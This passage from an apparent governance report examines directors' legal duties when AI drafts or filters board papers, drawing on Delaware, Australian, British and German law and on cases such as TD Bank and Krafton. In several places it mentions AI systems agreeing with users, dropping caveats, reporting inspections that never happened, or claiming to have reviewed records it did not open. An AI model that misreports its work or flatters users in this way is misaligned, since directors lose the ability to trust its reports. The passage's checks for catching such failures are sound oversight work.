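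These two parts of the judgment are also in tension. Lee and Middleton want boards to demand shorter board packs, but a director with a good summarising tool has less reason to complain about a long one. Bell asked in his lecture whether directors' use of AI would encourage managers to send even longer papers.

### Handing decisions to software

Boards also delegate decisions, and Bell's lecture covers what happens if software makes them. Section 198D of the Corporations Act allows directors to delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person". An AI system isn't a person, so a board that delegated a power directly to it would have no protection.

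A harder case arises when the board delegates to a human who uses AI. Suppose the lift company's board lets its chief operating officer decide when to take a lift out of service, and the officer has an AI agent make the decisions. Under section 190, directors are responsible for what a delegate does unless they believed in good faith, on reasonable grounds and after any inquiry the circumstances called for, that the delegate was "reliable and competent". Bell asks whether this means competent at the task, competent at using AI, or both. He also asks whether the officer has, in substance, passed the power to a machine. He left these questions open because, as a sitting judge, he may have to decide them.

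He did say that directors would have to justify trusting such a delegate given AI's known weaknesses, including its "seductive self-confidence" and its habit of agreeing with the user. He thought boards would be prudent to make managers disclose whether and how they had used AI in a report. The New Zealand law firm Simpson Grierson notes his warning that directors may lose the statutory protections if AI played a prominent role in a board's decision. New Zealand's Companies Act creates similar risks, according to the firm, although neither the lecture nor Australian case law binds courts there.

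### Directors who took ChatGPT's advice

The clearest Australian example of directors acting on a chatbot's advice involves Lanmar, a small engineering and consulting firm in Canberra. It had three equal shareholders, each owned by one of its directors. Two of the directors, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor, thought the third, Drew Landes, was not doing his share of the work, and they asked ChatGPT how to force him out.

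The Lawyer Mag's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* reports that ChatGPT produced a "resolution framework" that included performance management. ChatGPT had treated the dispute as an employment law matter, as if Landes were an underperforming employee rather than a co-owner with the same standing as the other two. Landes's company sued, and in *WLLHLL v Drebber* (2026) the New South Wales Supreme Court ruled that the other directors' conduct was oppressive under section 232 of the Corporations Act, which protects shareholders from unfair treatment. The Lawyer Mag describes the outcome as an order to sell the company, while Sladen Legal's *When artificial intelligence and the law collide* refers to a forced sale of shares on the open market.

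The claim was about how the majority treated Landes, so the case is not authority on when directors may rely on AI. But it shows what can go wrong when directors choose their own adviser and describe the problem in their own terms. A company lawyer would probably have asked at the first meeting who owned the shares. Drebber and O'Connor would have struggled to rely on section 189, which requires reasonable grounds for believing that the matter is within an adviser's competence.

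### Britain: independent judgment and reasonable care

Section 173 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. Bell points out that Australia's statute has no direct equivalent, although Australian directors must also consider matters properly and make up their own minds. The British duty allows directors to take advice. Lord Goldsmith, who helped take the bill through the House of Lords, explained that they may rely on other people's work as long as the final judgment is their own. A director can exercise independent judgment while using a chatbot to argue against a proposal, as long as they weigh its answers instead of voting for whatever it recommends.

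Under the section 174 duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence, directors must show the knowledge and skill reasonably expected of anyone doing their job, and use any extra knowledge they have. A retired teacher and a machine-learning engineer on the lift company's board would have to meet the same minimum standard, but the engineer would also be expected to know that a language model can omit a caveat or report an inspection that never happened.

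Britain has no statutory list of sources that directors may rely on. Judges have worked out the rules case by case, most usefully after the collapse of Barings, a London bank, in 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had hidden losses that reached £827 million, while reports to London showed large profits from supposedly low-risk trading. The High Court disqualified three senior executives from acting as directors. Mr Justice Jonathan Parker held that directors must keep learning enough about the business to do their job. They may trust the people below them to a reasonable extent, but they must still supervise the tasks they delegate.

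Those principles fit AI-written reports well, because Barings' problem was a stream of believable but false management information. But they don't give directors fixed steps to follow. A court would look at how important the subject was, who prepared the paper and whether anything in it was too good to be true. Even if it found a breach, section 1157 would allow it to excuse a director who had acted honestly and reasonably and ought fairly to be excused.

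### Germany: the plausibility check

Large German companies have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the management board. Members of both must act with the care of a diligent and conscientious manager, and if the company sues them, they have to prove that they did.

German courts have been more willing than Delaware courts to judge whether a company's reporting system worked. In 2013 a Munich court ordered Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, a former chief financial officer of Siemens, to pay the company €15 million because its management board had not set up an effective system to prevent bribery. Siemens had rules and compliance staff, which would have been a strong defence to a reporting-system claim in Delaware. Neubürger appealed and later settled for far less.

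The main ruling on relying on experts is the 2011 ISION decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. ISION, an internet company, had issued new shares in return for something that German law does not accept as payment for shares. After the company became insolvent, its administrator sued members of both boards, who pointed out that a law firm had worked on the transaction.

The court held that hiring a law firm was not enough. Directors who lack the expertise to judge a legal question themselves must:

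- give the adviser a full account of the company's situation and the documents needed to answer the question;
- choose an adviser who is independent and professionally qualified in that subject; and
- subject the advice to a careful plausibility check.

The court also set a higher standard for supervisory board members with professional expertise in the subject, much as section 174 does in Britain. A 2015 ruling explained that, for the plausibility check, directors must check whether the adviser had all the necessary information, took it into account, and answered every question the facts raised without contradicting themselves. Directors don't have to redo the legal analysis.

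A chatbot can't meet the second condition because it has no profession or qualifications. A lawyer who drafts an opinion with AI can meet it, but the directors still have to read the opinion. For example, if the lift company asked whether its doors complied with safety law, directors with no legal training could notice that the opinion discussed only offices, although the company also maintains lifts in hospitals, and ask why.

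The check works less well on information that has already been filtered. Directors can give an adviser only the documents the company has, and if software closed the report about the hospital door as a duplicate, the adviser may receive a log without it. The adviser's opinion could then be wrong even if it is complete and consistent. ISION also concerns expert advice on the law. German directors have more freedom to trust routine reports from their own staff, provided they supervise the staff and have no reason for doubt.

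### The four systems compared

No court in any of these jurisdictions appears to have decided a case about an AI-written board paper. The answers below are therefore inferred from existing rules, and those in the last column are the least certain.

| System | Standard | What a director handed an AI-written paper has to do | If nobody at the company checked the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Bad faith for oversight claims | Rely in good faith on the officer who presents it, and ask questions if the circumstances call for them | Directors could argue that it is a company record, which is more convincing for figures than for commentary |
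| Australia | Reasonable care, judged objectively | Read and understand it, assess it independently, and inquire into anything that would make a prudent director suspicious | Directors probably lose the presumption that their reliance was reasonable |
| Britain | Reasonable care, with more expected of directors who have special knowledge | Form their own judgment, know the business well enough to question the paper, and supervise the people responsible for it | The court weighs all the circumstances, and may excuse directors who acted honestly and reasonably |
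| Germany | Care of a diligent and conscientious manager, which directors have to prove | For expert advice, check that a qualified, independent adviser had the facts and answered the question consistently; for staff reports, supervise and follow up doubts | The software does not count as a qualified adviser, so directors have to justify their reliance in some other way |

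## What counts as a warning when a machine does the filtering?

Zurn's 2026 Boeing ruling means directors aren't liable for ignoring a red flag that never reached them. That would protect the lift company's board if its software closed the hospital door report and a visitor later fell down the shaft. A claim that the board failed to set up a reporting system would also be weak, because the company had one and the board received its results every quarter. Directors are therefore better protected when the software loses more warnings, provided they don't find out how unreliable it is.

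No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). So any account of how judges would treat a faulty filter is a prediction from cases in which people did the filtering.

### Warnings about the filter itself

Matera's 2026 paper *From Red Flags to Black Boxes* is the fullest attempt at such a prediction. Matera accepts that directors aren't liable just because a model missed something, since that would turn the test of bad faith into a test of carelessness. But directors can still be warned about the monitoring system itself. If they learn that it is missing cases and do nothing, a judge may infer that they knowingly neglected their duty.

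Matera calls these warnings "second-order red flags" and gives several examples:

- drift, meaning that a model becomes less accurate as the cases it handles change;
- alert rates that fall, or that stay level for no clear reason; and
- a conflict between the software's results and outside evidence, such as a regulator's enforcement action or a whistleblower's complaint.

A conflict between the dashboard and outside events is the easiest warning for a board to use. If the dashboard shows no serious door faults in a quarter when the safety regulator opens an inquiry into the company's doors, a director needs no technical knowledge to see that something is wrong.

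Existing cases give the idea some support. In her Teligent ruling, McCormick quoted a 2003 decision under which a red flag can alert directors to misconduct or to "the weakness of the corporation's internal controls". She also described a 2020 case in which the red flags were a former employee's lawsuit and a Justice Department subpoena, both from outside the company. The judge could infer that the directors knew about both because the board had disclosed them in Securities and Exchange Commission filings.

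Alert rates are less useful. A board can't learn much from the rates alone if it should worry whether they rise, fall or stay level.

### Why the number of alerts says little

Suppose the lift company has grown, and its staff now file 10,000 incident reports a quarter, of which 20 are serious. Software flags some reports for the safety team and closes the rest. It catches 90% of the serious ones, so on average it flags 18 and misses two. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,980, or about 200. The safety team therefore receives about 218 reports, of which roughly one in 12 is serious.

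If the software catches 90% of serious reports and there are 20 in a quarter, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. In the other 88% of quarters it misses at least one. This assumes that its mistakes are independent. If it tends to miss similar reports together, such as everything from hospitals, it will have more quarters with no misses, but the remaining quarters will have more misses on average.

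Suppose the company installs new door controllers, and technicians start describing faults in words the software has rarely processed. The software's catch rate falls to 60%.

| Average per quarter | 90% catch rate | 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious reports flagged | 18 | 12 |
| Serious reports missed | 2 | 8 |
| Other reports flagged by mistake | About 200 | About 200 |
| Total flags | About 218 | About 212 |

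The software now misses four times as many serious reports, yet the total number of flags has fallen by six, or less than 3%. The number of mistaken flags would typically vary by about 14 from quarter to quarter by chance, so nobody looking at the dashboard would notice the drop.

A more detailed dashboard could mislead the board more. If the safety team reviewed every flag and told the board how many incidents proved serious, the reported number would drop from 18 to 12. Directors might well credit the team with cutting serious incidents by a third. Only a sample of the closed reports would show whether the lifts or the software had changed.

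Comparing the number of alerts with the size of the business also helps a little. If the company had taken on 30% more lifts and the number of alerts had stayed at 218, directors would have good reason to ask why. This is probably the most useful way to read Matera's point about unexplained stability.

### Would a judge treat these signs as red flags?

Boeing's directors received something close to one of Matera's signs. In December 2023, a month before the door plug blew off, they learned from an update that employees had filed fewer reports that year through Speak Up, the company's scheme for raising safety concerns. The decline could have meant that employees had fewer problems to report, or that they were afraid to report them. Zurn mentioned the update in a footnote, as an example of the regular reporting the board received.

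She also set aside several accounts of retaliation against whistleblowers because the shareholders had not shown that the board knew of them. A complaint that contradicts the software's results therefore helps a shareholder only if it reaches the directors. Companies also use AI to filter internal complaints, as Matera notes, so the same kind of software could filter out both the incident and the complaint about it.

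Even a clear report that the software was failing might not count as a warning. Boeing's directors knew for years that one control, the stamping of finished work, was not improving, but Zurn saw only a "yellow flag" because managers were working on it. Suppose the lift company's board learns in March that the software catches 60% of serious reports, and managers promise to retrain it. If managers then report new efforts but little progress every quarter, the directors would probably be safe from liability under her reasoning.

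The directors could also argue that the warning was too general. Zurn required a close connection between the red flag and the harm, and a low catch rate shows that the software is missing serious reports but not which ones. A shareholder would have a better case if the software sorted only door faults than if it sorted everything from door faults to office injuries. With these limits, Matera's theory would mainly apply to boards that heard of a failing monitor and did nothing.

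In Teligent, the defect was that managers chose whether to report on a central compliance risk. Software that sends every serious incident to the board would remove that choice only if managers couldn't change what it treats as serious. If an operations manager can raise the threshold without telling anyone, managers have the same discretion as Teligent's executives, though they exercise it once, by changing a setting, rather than before every meeting. A shareholder could then also cite that ruling to claim that the board had no real reporting system.

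The directors would answer that they had a safety committee and regular reports, which Teligent's board lacked, and that even a flawed system counts as a system. That defense would usually succeed, but it would be much less convincing if the board had never asked who controlled the settings or whether anyone had tested them.

### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, ran a money-laundering monitoring system with enormous gaps for more than a decade while its boards received reports about the system's problems. The system used fixed rules, which the bank called scenarios, rather than AI, and analysts reviewed its alerts.

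TD Bank and its American parent company reached plea agreements in October 2024 over charges that included failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. They agreed to pay a fine of about $1.43 billion and forfeit another $452 million. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which they admitted, from about 2011 the bank's screening system did not cover domestic ACH payments (electronic transfers between American banks, such as wages and bills), most cheques, or transfers between accounts at TD Bank itself. Between January 2018 and April 2024 it left out 92% of all transactions, worth $18.3 trillion. Many of them carried little risk, but the bank had never systematically reviewed whether to keep excluding them.

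In about 2011 the bank switched off several rules for detecting large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them, and left them off until late 2022. Meanwhile, a money-laundering group put more than $122 million in cash into one account without setting off an automated alert. One of the disabled rules would have produced about 161. When the bank began to screen payments made through Zelle, an app for sending money to other people, its rules flagged customers who received more than $10,000 in five days, although Zelle customers could move no more than $10,000 in 30 days. Executives told the bank's regulator that it was monitoring Zelle.

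The boards knew some of this, because directors heard about certain concerns of regulators and auditors and about the findings of internal audit, the team that checks management's controls. In 2020 internal audit reported that the bank had no formal process for adding new rules. The bank's regulator had raised the same problem in 2013, and it was still unresolved in 2021. The Department of Justice also states that senior figures, including some on the American parent's audit committee, knew of systemic deficiencies at various times.

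FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, gives more detail in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). TD Bank neither admitted nor denied the parts of the order that go beyond its plea. Reports to the boards rated the queue of alerts awaiting review "red" from 2016 to 2019 and "green" in 2020, after the bank hired more staff and paid overtime. FinCEN found no evidence that, until late in the period, anyone had told the boards about the gaps in what the system screened.

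The improvement in the queue was real, but it measured only how quickly analysts dealt with the alerts they had and did not cover payments that the software never examined. Screening those payments would have created more alerts and probably turned the queue red again. When managers considered changes to the rules on high-risk countries, they approved only those that would not increase the number of alerts.

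Some reports about the software's coverage were also wrong. A 2017 internal assessment correctly recorded that nobody was monitoring domestic ACH payments. Later assessments stated that the system covered ACH payments, when it covered only the small share that were international. Nobody had tested the coverage, and the senior officer responsible for compliance had delegated review of these assessments to subordinates. A director who asked whether the system covered ACH payments might have been confidently but wrongly told that it did.

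Matera's theory fits the TD Bank case well. The regulators' repeated criticism, the unresolved audit findings and the launch of new products without new rules were signs that the monitor was failing. Neither the plea nor FinCEN's order decided whether any director had breached a duty, and directors could have pointed to managers' plans to fix the problems, as Boeing's directors did. But American law requires banks to run an adequate monitoring programme, so signs that TD Bank's programme was inadequate were also signs that the bank was breaking the law. At a company with no legal duty to sort its incident reports, a shareholder would have to link a faulty filter to some other breach.

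### Does a board know what its systems hold?

A company can be liable for conduct its directors never knew about. TD Bank accepted responsibility for its employees' acts, and in the civil case FinCEN had to show only reckless disregard or wilful blindness. A Delaware oversight claim against directors, however, depends on their own state of mind.

A company can have a warning on file that nobody has noticed. Throughout 2020, TD Bank's senior compliance officer received regular reports on customers' cash activity. The February report singled out two companies that had bought $8.5 million in bank cheques, almost all with cash. Both belonged to a money-laundering network. The officer later explained that she had not read the reports carefully because she assumed other executives were receiving them, but she was the only recipient. Under Delaware law, that explanation would describe carelessness,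 perhaps gross carelessness, rather than bad faith.

AI makes it easier for directors to find warnings in company records. A director whose AI assistant can search the incident log could ask whether a lift door had ever opened onto an empty shaft and get an answer in seconds. Delaware judges describe a red flag as something waved in a director's face or "visible to the careful observer". Shareholders may argue that a warning is visible if a director could have found it by asking one question. The argument would probably fail, because a director who never thought to ask has not consciously disregarded anything. Even in Australia, where carelessness is enough for liability, Justice Lee judged Star's non-executives on the information that had reached them.

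Directors lose this protection if they deliberately avoid learning about problems. The Delaware test covers boards that consciously fail to monitor their reporting system, "thus disabling themselves from being informed". If the lift company's directors told managers to stop sending incident details because a lawyer might read them, a court could well infer bad faith from that instruction.

A summary that leaves out a warning raises a different problem, because the full warning did reach the director. Suppose page 143 contains a plain warning that a hospital door opened onto an empty shaft, but a director reads only a chatbot's summary, which omits the warning. At the start of a lawsuit, a judge would probably assume that directors had read their papers. In *Clovis*, a 2019 case about a drug trial, shareholders relied on the detailed information that the board had reviewed at every meeting.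 The director could later prove that they read only the summary. They would be admitting carelessness to disprove bad faith, but in Delaware this could work because exculpation clauses cover carelessness.

### What prompts and logs could prove

A chatbot's history can reveal more about what someone was thinking than minutes or emails do, as the South Korean games publisher Krafton discovered.

Krafton had bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*, and had agreed to pay up to $250 million more if the studio did well. Krafton's chief executive came to fear the deal was too generous and asked ChatGPT for help. Krafton then dismissed the studio's three leaders and took over its operations. On March 16, 2026, the Court of Chancery ruled that this breached the contract (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026, *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*).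 It ordered Krafton to reinstate the studio's chief executive. Vice Chancellor Lori Will wrote that Krafton's chief executive had used the chatbot "to contrive a corporate 'takeover' strategy" (Fortune, 2026).

According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026), the chats helped show that Krafton's stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext. This was a contract dispute, not an oversight case, but bad faith also depends on the gap between what people said and what they intended. People may type things to a chatbot that they would not send to a colleague. If a manager at the lift company had asked one to "make the door faults sound routine", the prompt would be far better evidence of intent than the finished board paper. The law firm Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that executives' use of AI may not be privileged if it doesn't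 involve legal advice from a lawyer. The other side in a lawsuit may therefore be able to obtain such prompts.

The filter's logs, if the company kept them, could show when the software received the hospital report, what score it gave the report, which settings applied and who had last changed them. They would not show that any director knew about the report. The Department of Justice had the same difficulty with some of its most vivid evidence at TD Bank. In 2021 an employee who worked on the monitoring technology asked a manager what "the bad guys" thought of the bank, and the manager replied, "Easy target". The messages show that staff understood the weakness, but directors were not part of the conversation.

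A director's own chatbot history could help either side. It might show that the summary left out the warning, or that the director asked whether the door faults were serious, was clearly told they were, and did nothing. Matera likewise expects the fuller records that AI creates to help some boards and hurt others, depending on how well each board supervised its systems.

Shareholders will rarely see prompts and logs before they sue, because section 220 now generally limits them to formal records. They could get them later if the case survives the directors' motion to dismiss. Regulators and bankruptcy administrators have better access but may not get everything. Teligent's administrator had the managers' emails but lacked the directors' own communications, as McCormick pointed out when she dismissed the red-flags claim. Chats on a director's personal account would probably be just as hard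 to reach.

Lawyers are already advising boards on which records to keep. Neely suggests that a board's policy on AI tools should also cover what directors may share with them and how long the provider retains it. Deleting records quickly, before any lawsuit is expected, leaves less for an opponent to find, but it also destroys evidence that could clear a careful director. A company that deletes its filter's logs after 30 days will struggle to find out in June why the software closed the hospital report in March.

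## What should directors check, and how?

A board can most reliably learn whether software is losing serious incidents by having someone plant known cases in the system and count how many it reports. No court requires that test. Regulators and professional bodies mostly ask for named owners, good records and human review, which catch only some kinds of error.

Directors carry out few of these checks themselves. Their job is to decide what the company should test and how often, pick testers who don't answer to the managers using the software, and ask for the results.

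### What courts require

In the 2026 Boeing ruling, Zurn repeated that the duty of oversight "does not demand omniscience", even about a company's most critical operations. The lift company's directors could probably meet that duty by getting regular door reports from untested software, as long as nothing had warned them that the software was faulty.

Judges in Australia, Britain and Germany could expect more of directors, because carelessness is enough for liability there. They might ask whether a reasonable director would have wanted to know how often the company's software missed faults that can kill people. As the tests become cheaper and more familiar, directors will find it harder to justify never having asked.

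### What bank regulators expect

Banks face the most detailed expectations about what a board should receive. The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that many of them could not add up their own risks across the whole group. The response was the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), a standard that national regulators apply to the world's largest banks. Several of its expectations fit AI-written reports well:

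- The board decides what it needs to be told, and tells senior managers when their reports fall short.
- The board knows what its reports don't cover, such as a subsidiary whose data is missing.
- A report leaves out information only if including it would not have changed anyone's decision, and the bank can explain what it left out.
- Staff compare reports with the underlying data and explain any differences.
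- Independent people with expertise in data and reporting check that the whole process works as intended.

The rule on omissions is the most demanding for a company that uses AI. Managers can explain why they left out a risk they considered minor, but not why an AI summary left out the hospital door if they never noticed the omission.

The committee also wanted banks to automate most of this work, because people make mistakes when they copy figures between spreadsheets, but it allowed for human intervention where a task needs professional judgement. A language model that decides which incidents matter automates that judgement too, so the committee's 2013 preference for automation is a poor argument for trusting the model.

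The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. In its *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024), the ECB expects each bank to make one or two executives responsible for its data rules, and to name an owner who answers for each important figure from the first entry to the final report. Banks should also keep a register of known data faults, with the cause, severity and repair deadline of each. The ECB can impose higher capital requirements on banks that fall short and, in severe cases, remove directors.

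Even with those powers, the ECB has struggled to get results. A review that began in 2016 found that none of the 25 banks it examined fully followed the Basel principles, and in 2024 the ECB wrote that adequate capabilities were "still the exception". The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) reports that banks still find it difficult and expensive to trace data back to its source. Their use of AI for this work is at an early stage.

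American regulators have separate guidance on the statistical models that banks use to estimate things like credit losses. In April 2026 they replaced the 2011 version. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to force changes. It also recommends comparing a model's output with what later happens.

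But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", although banks should still decide on suitable controls for them. The guidance also excludes software that applies fixed rules without any statistical theory, which probably includes the rules TD Bank used to detect money laundering. It would therefore cover a bank's machine-learning alert filter but not a chatbot that summarised the alerts for the board. Nobody can enforce the guidance, since regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, reported in July that regulators still only planned to ask the industry for information about generative and agentic AI.

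Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, issued its own principles on models in 2023. Their definition of a model can include systems with qualitative output, so they could cover a language model that grades alerts. The regulator also expects the board to approve the bank's approach to model risk.

### Guidance for other companies

The lift company isn't a bank, so none of this binds it. If it had a main listing in London, it would have to follow the UK Corporate Governance Code or explain why it hadn't. Provision 29 requires the board to review the company's material controls, including controls over reporting, at least once a year. The board must also declare in the annual report whether those controls were effective at the year end, and describe any that were not. The provision applies to financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2026, so most companies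 will make their first declaration in 2027.

Provision 29 may do more than any AI-specific guidance to make boards test their software. If a program decides which lift faults reach the safety team, directors could hardly deny that it is a material control, and they would want evidence before declaring it effective. Dotto's list of questions that boards should be able to answer on the record covers Provision 29 and whether directors know where staff use AI below board level.

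American companies have no equivalent declaration covering all their controls. Most public companies assess their controls over financial reporting with a framework from COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations. Under the framework, companies should use relevant, good-quality information and keep checking that their controls work. COSO has also published guidance on applying the framework to generative AI.

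Professional bodies give boards more practical advice. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) says a company should keep a register of how managers and directors use AI, and the company secretary should act as a gatekeeper who stops managers relying too heavily on unverified AI. AICD's *AI use by directors and boards* also treats failure to verify AI output as a red flag. In Britain, the Chartered Governance Institute's *Digital Boardroom Governance*, published in November 2026, starts from the position that new technology has not changed directors' responsibilities.

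This advice relies on human review, which many organisations have adopted. In Dotto's survey, 46 of 73 respondents had a person audit AI-generated content. Only 20 had assessed the risks of third-party AI, and five had a board policy on when to switch an AI system off. Human review is worth having, but experienced radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions from a machine, and reviewers can't correct incident reports they never receive.

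### Seven checks

| Check | Who does the work | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | Authors of papers, with the company secretary | Where software shaped a report | Undeclared use, and the errors themselves |
| Named owner | An executive | Errors that conflict with what the owner knows | Cases the software removed before the owner saw them |
| Tracing to source | Finance or data staff | Invented facts, lost caveats, unfinished work reported as done | Omissions |
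| Random sampling | Internal audit | How often statements are wrong | Omissions and rare errors |
| Planted cases | Internal audit or an outside tester | The share of serious cases that software loses | Kinds of case nobody thought to plant |
| Independent channels | Internal audit, staff who handle whistleblowers, directors on site visits | Real incidents that contradict the reports | Problems nobody notices or dares to mention |
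| Regular review of the tool | People independent of its users | Decline after an update or a change in the business | Failures between reviews |

### Who wrote it, and who answers for it

A disclosure is useful only if it names each step in preparing the information. At the foot of page 143, the lift company could print: "Software sorted the incident log. Copilot drafted the commentary. The safety manager checked it against the log on April 3." A director who reads that can ask how well the software sorts. A general statement such as "AI tools may have assisted in preparing this paper" would soon appear on every page without giving directors useful information.

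The sorting step matters most and is the easiest to leave out, because the author of the paper may not think of it as AI. *When risk gets lost in the noise* (Shackell and Williams, 2026) advises companies to agree a common position on how managers use AI to prepare board packs and how directors use it to read them. Some staff will still hide what they do. In Dotto's survey, 49 of 73 respondents reported at least occasional use of unauthorised public tools. A company secretary can make hiding it harder by requiring the line on AI use in every paper, including those written without AI. An author who used a chatbot would then have to make a false statement to hide it.

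At the lift company, the chief operating officer answers for page 143, and someone else should answer for the software's settings. That person should record every change to what counts as "serious" and report it to the board's safety committee, so that nobody can quietly raise the threshold.

Each owner should also state what they checked, because a signature under "reviewed" could mean they spent two hours with the incident log or 30 seconds with the draft.

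### Tracing figures to their source

To trace a figure, somebody starts with the number in the board paper and works back to the original entries. If the paper reports eleven door faults, a member of the finance or data team should be able to produce the eleven log entries. If it states that inspectors examined the controllers in February, there should be an inspection report.

The same person can compare totals. Suppose technicians file 10,000 reports in a quarter and the software flags 218. It should have closed the other 9,782. If it closed fewer, some reports are missing. Matching totals don't show that the software closed the right reports.

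Claims that a job is complete also need to be checked against records. When an AI agent reports that it reviewed all 214 maintenance records, its access log will show how many it opened, and asking the agent is no substitute for checking that log.

At each meeting, directors can choose one number from the pack and ask the executive to bring the records behind it next time. Managers won't know which number directors will choose, so they have a reason to keep the records for all of them. Boards could also ask to see a few incident reports in their original words, since a summary can soften them. The technician's two sentences about the hospital door would take ten seconds to read.

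Telstra's company secretary, Craig Emery, told Bolton that directors using AI need to be able to see where information comes from and validate it. Many tools now link to their sources, which makes tracing quicker, but someone still has to open the links and confirm that each source supports the sentence citing it.

### Sampling statements

Nobody has time to trace every statement in a 220-page pack, but a random sample can show roughly how many are wrong. If 5% of the statements are wrong, the chance that one picked at random is correct is 0.95, and the chance that 59 are all correct is 0.95 to the 59th power, or about 4.8%. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely. If the auditor finds no errors in 59 randomly chosen statements, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

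An auditor who finds no errors in a sample can estimate the highest likely error rate by dividing three by the number of statements checked. For 59 statements, that is about 5%, and getting below 1% takes about 300 statements without an error. If one of the 59 is wrong, the auditor has to check 93 in all, with no further errors, to support the same 5% limit.

If each page contains ten checkable statements, the pack has 2,200 of them, and more than 100 could be wrong even at an error rate below 5%. Internal audit should therefore take a larger sample from the papers on critical risks, such as door safety, than from the rest.

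The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor notices only half of them, a sample of 59 statements from a pack with a 5% error rate would appear clean about 22% of the time. The auditor would need to check 119 statements to be as confident as before. Auditors are most likely to miss lost caveats, because people disagree about which wording sounds more certain. A random number generator should choose the statements, since managers would naturally offer the ones they can support.

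An auditor who samples statements from the pack won't find what was left out. Sampling the reports that the software closed can reveal omissions, but the sample must be large because serious cases among them are rare. Suppose the filter's catch rate has fallen to 60%, so that eight of the 9,788 reports it has closed are serious. An auditor who reads 59 at random has less than a 5% chance of finding any of the eight. A 95% chance of finding at least one would require reading about 3,050, which would take about 50 hours at a minute each.

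A narrower search is more efficient for dangers the company already worries about. If 300 of the closed reports mention doors, one person can read them all in an afternoon.

### Planting known cases

Companies can test software the way Boeing tested its inspectors, by planting problems for it to find. Debris left inside a plane during assembly can damage it, so inspectors search for stray tools and parts. Under Boeing's "Gold Coin program", staff deliberately leave objects on aircraft for inspectors to find. Zurn records in a footnote that managers were expanding the program, according to a June 2022 safety report to directors. Airports test their X-ray screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags.

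The lift company's internal auditors could write 50 reports of serious incidents, mix them into the log and count how many the software flags. A filter that catches 90% of serious reports will flag about 45, and one that catches 60% will flag about 30. The result varies by chance, so the board should set a pass mark before the test. This table shows the results with a pass mark of 40.

| Filter's real catch rate | Average number found out of 50 | Chance of finding at least 40 |
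|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 99% |
| 80% | 40 | 58% |
| 70% | 35 | 8% |
| 60% | 30 | 0.2% |

The test reliably distinguishes a good filter from a bad one but is less informative about filters in between. If the software finds 45 of 50 planted cases, its real catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%. By the same arithmetic as in the previous check, if 59 cases are planted and a filter finds them all, it very probably catches more than 95% of similar cases.

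The test result applies only to cases like the ones the auditors write. If they write fifty reports that begin "SERIOUS SAFETY INCIDENT", the software will pass easily. They should copy the way technicians really write, including the two flat sentences about the hospital door and the "moderate" grade. The auditors can adapt past incidents by changing the details, and they should include equipment that is new to the company. The team that runs the software shouldn't write the cases, and the auditors should write new ones for each test so that nobody can tune the software to pass.

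The auditors also have to choose where to insert the test cases. Hiding more objects for inspectors to find would not have prevented Boeing's door plug accident, because nobody inspected that work. At TD Bank, feeding suspicious payments straight into the monitoring software would not have revealed that other payments never reached it. Sending them through an ordinary account would have, because no alerts would have appeared. The lift company should plant its cases where a technician types the first entry.

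If internal audit planted cases in a live log, the software would flag about 45 invented incidents in a quarter when it normally flags 18 real ones, and the safety team might send technicians to lifts that work perfectly. Internal audit could intercept the planted cases as soon as the software flags them, or it could use a copy of the system, though the test would then no longer cover the staff who work with it. Either way, internal audit needs a secret list of the planted cases to keep them out of the totals for the board and the regulator.

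The same method works on summaries. A tester can take an old board pack, list 20 facts that turned out to matter, and count how many appear in the chatbot's summary. A company could run this test before its directors start using an approved summarising tool.

### Channels that bypass the software

Planted cases test only the dangers that somebody imagined. For the rest, a board needs information that reaches it by another route.

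Internal audit is the most regular of these checks. The ECB expects internal auditors to periodically review a bank's data and reporting, including the work of the team that validates them. The auditors need to report directly to the board's audit committee, because the managers who choose the software have an interest in it appearing to work well.

Whistleblowers can report things that no audit plan includes. But a count of complaints, like the one Boeing's directors received about Speak Up, doesn't tell a board what the complaints were. The lift company's board could require that any complaint about a hidden or downgraded safety report go straight to the chair of the safety committee, in the employee's own words. If software sorts the complaints first, the channel isn't independent of the software.

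Directors can also check what outsiders write to the company. A rule requiring managers to forward every letter from a safety regulator in full within a week would have given Teligent's directors nine letters from the Food and Drug Administration. Insurance claims and complaints from hospitals could provide similar evidence about doors. Shackell and Williams, who advise boards, suggest that when managers report no red flags, directors should ask themselves whether they are satisfied that none exist.

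Site visits cost very little. A director can ask a technician "What's the worst thing you reported last quarter?" and look for the answer in the board pack. If it isn't there, the director has found an omission or a difference of opinion about what matters, and either is worth discussing with the chief operating officer. Asking this question is also one of the few ways to detect misplaced emphasis, which comparing the pack with its sources will not reveal.

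### Reviewing the tool

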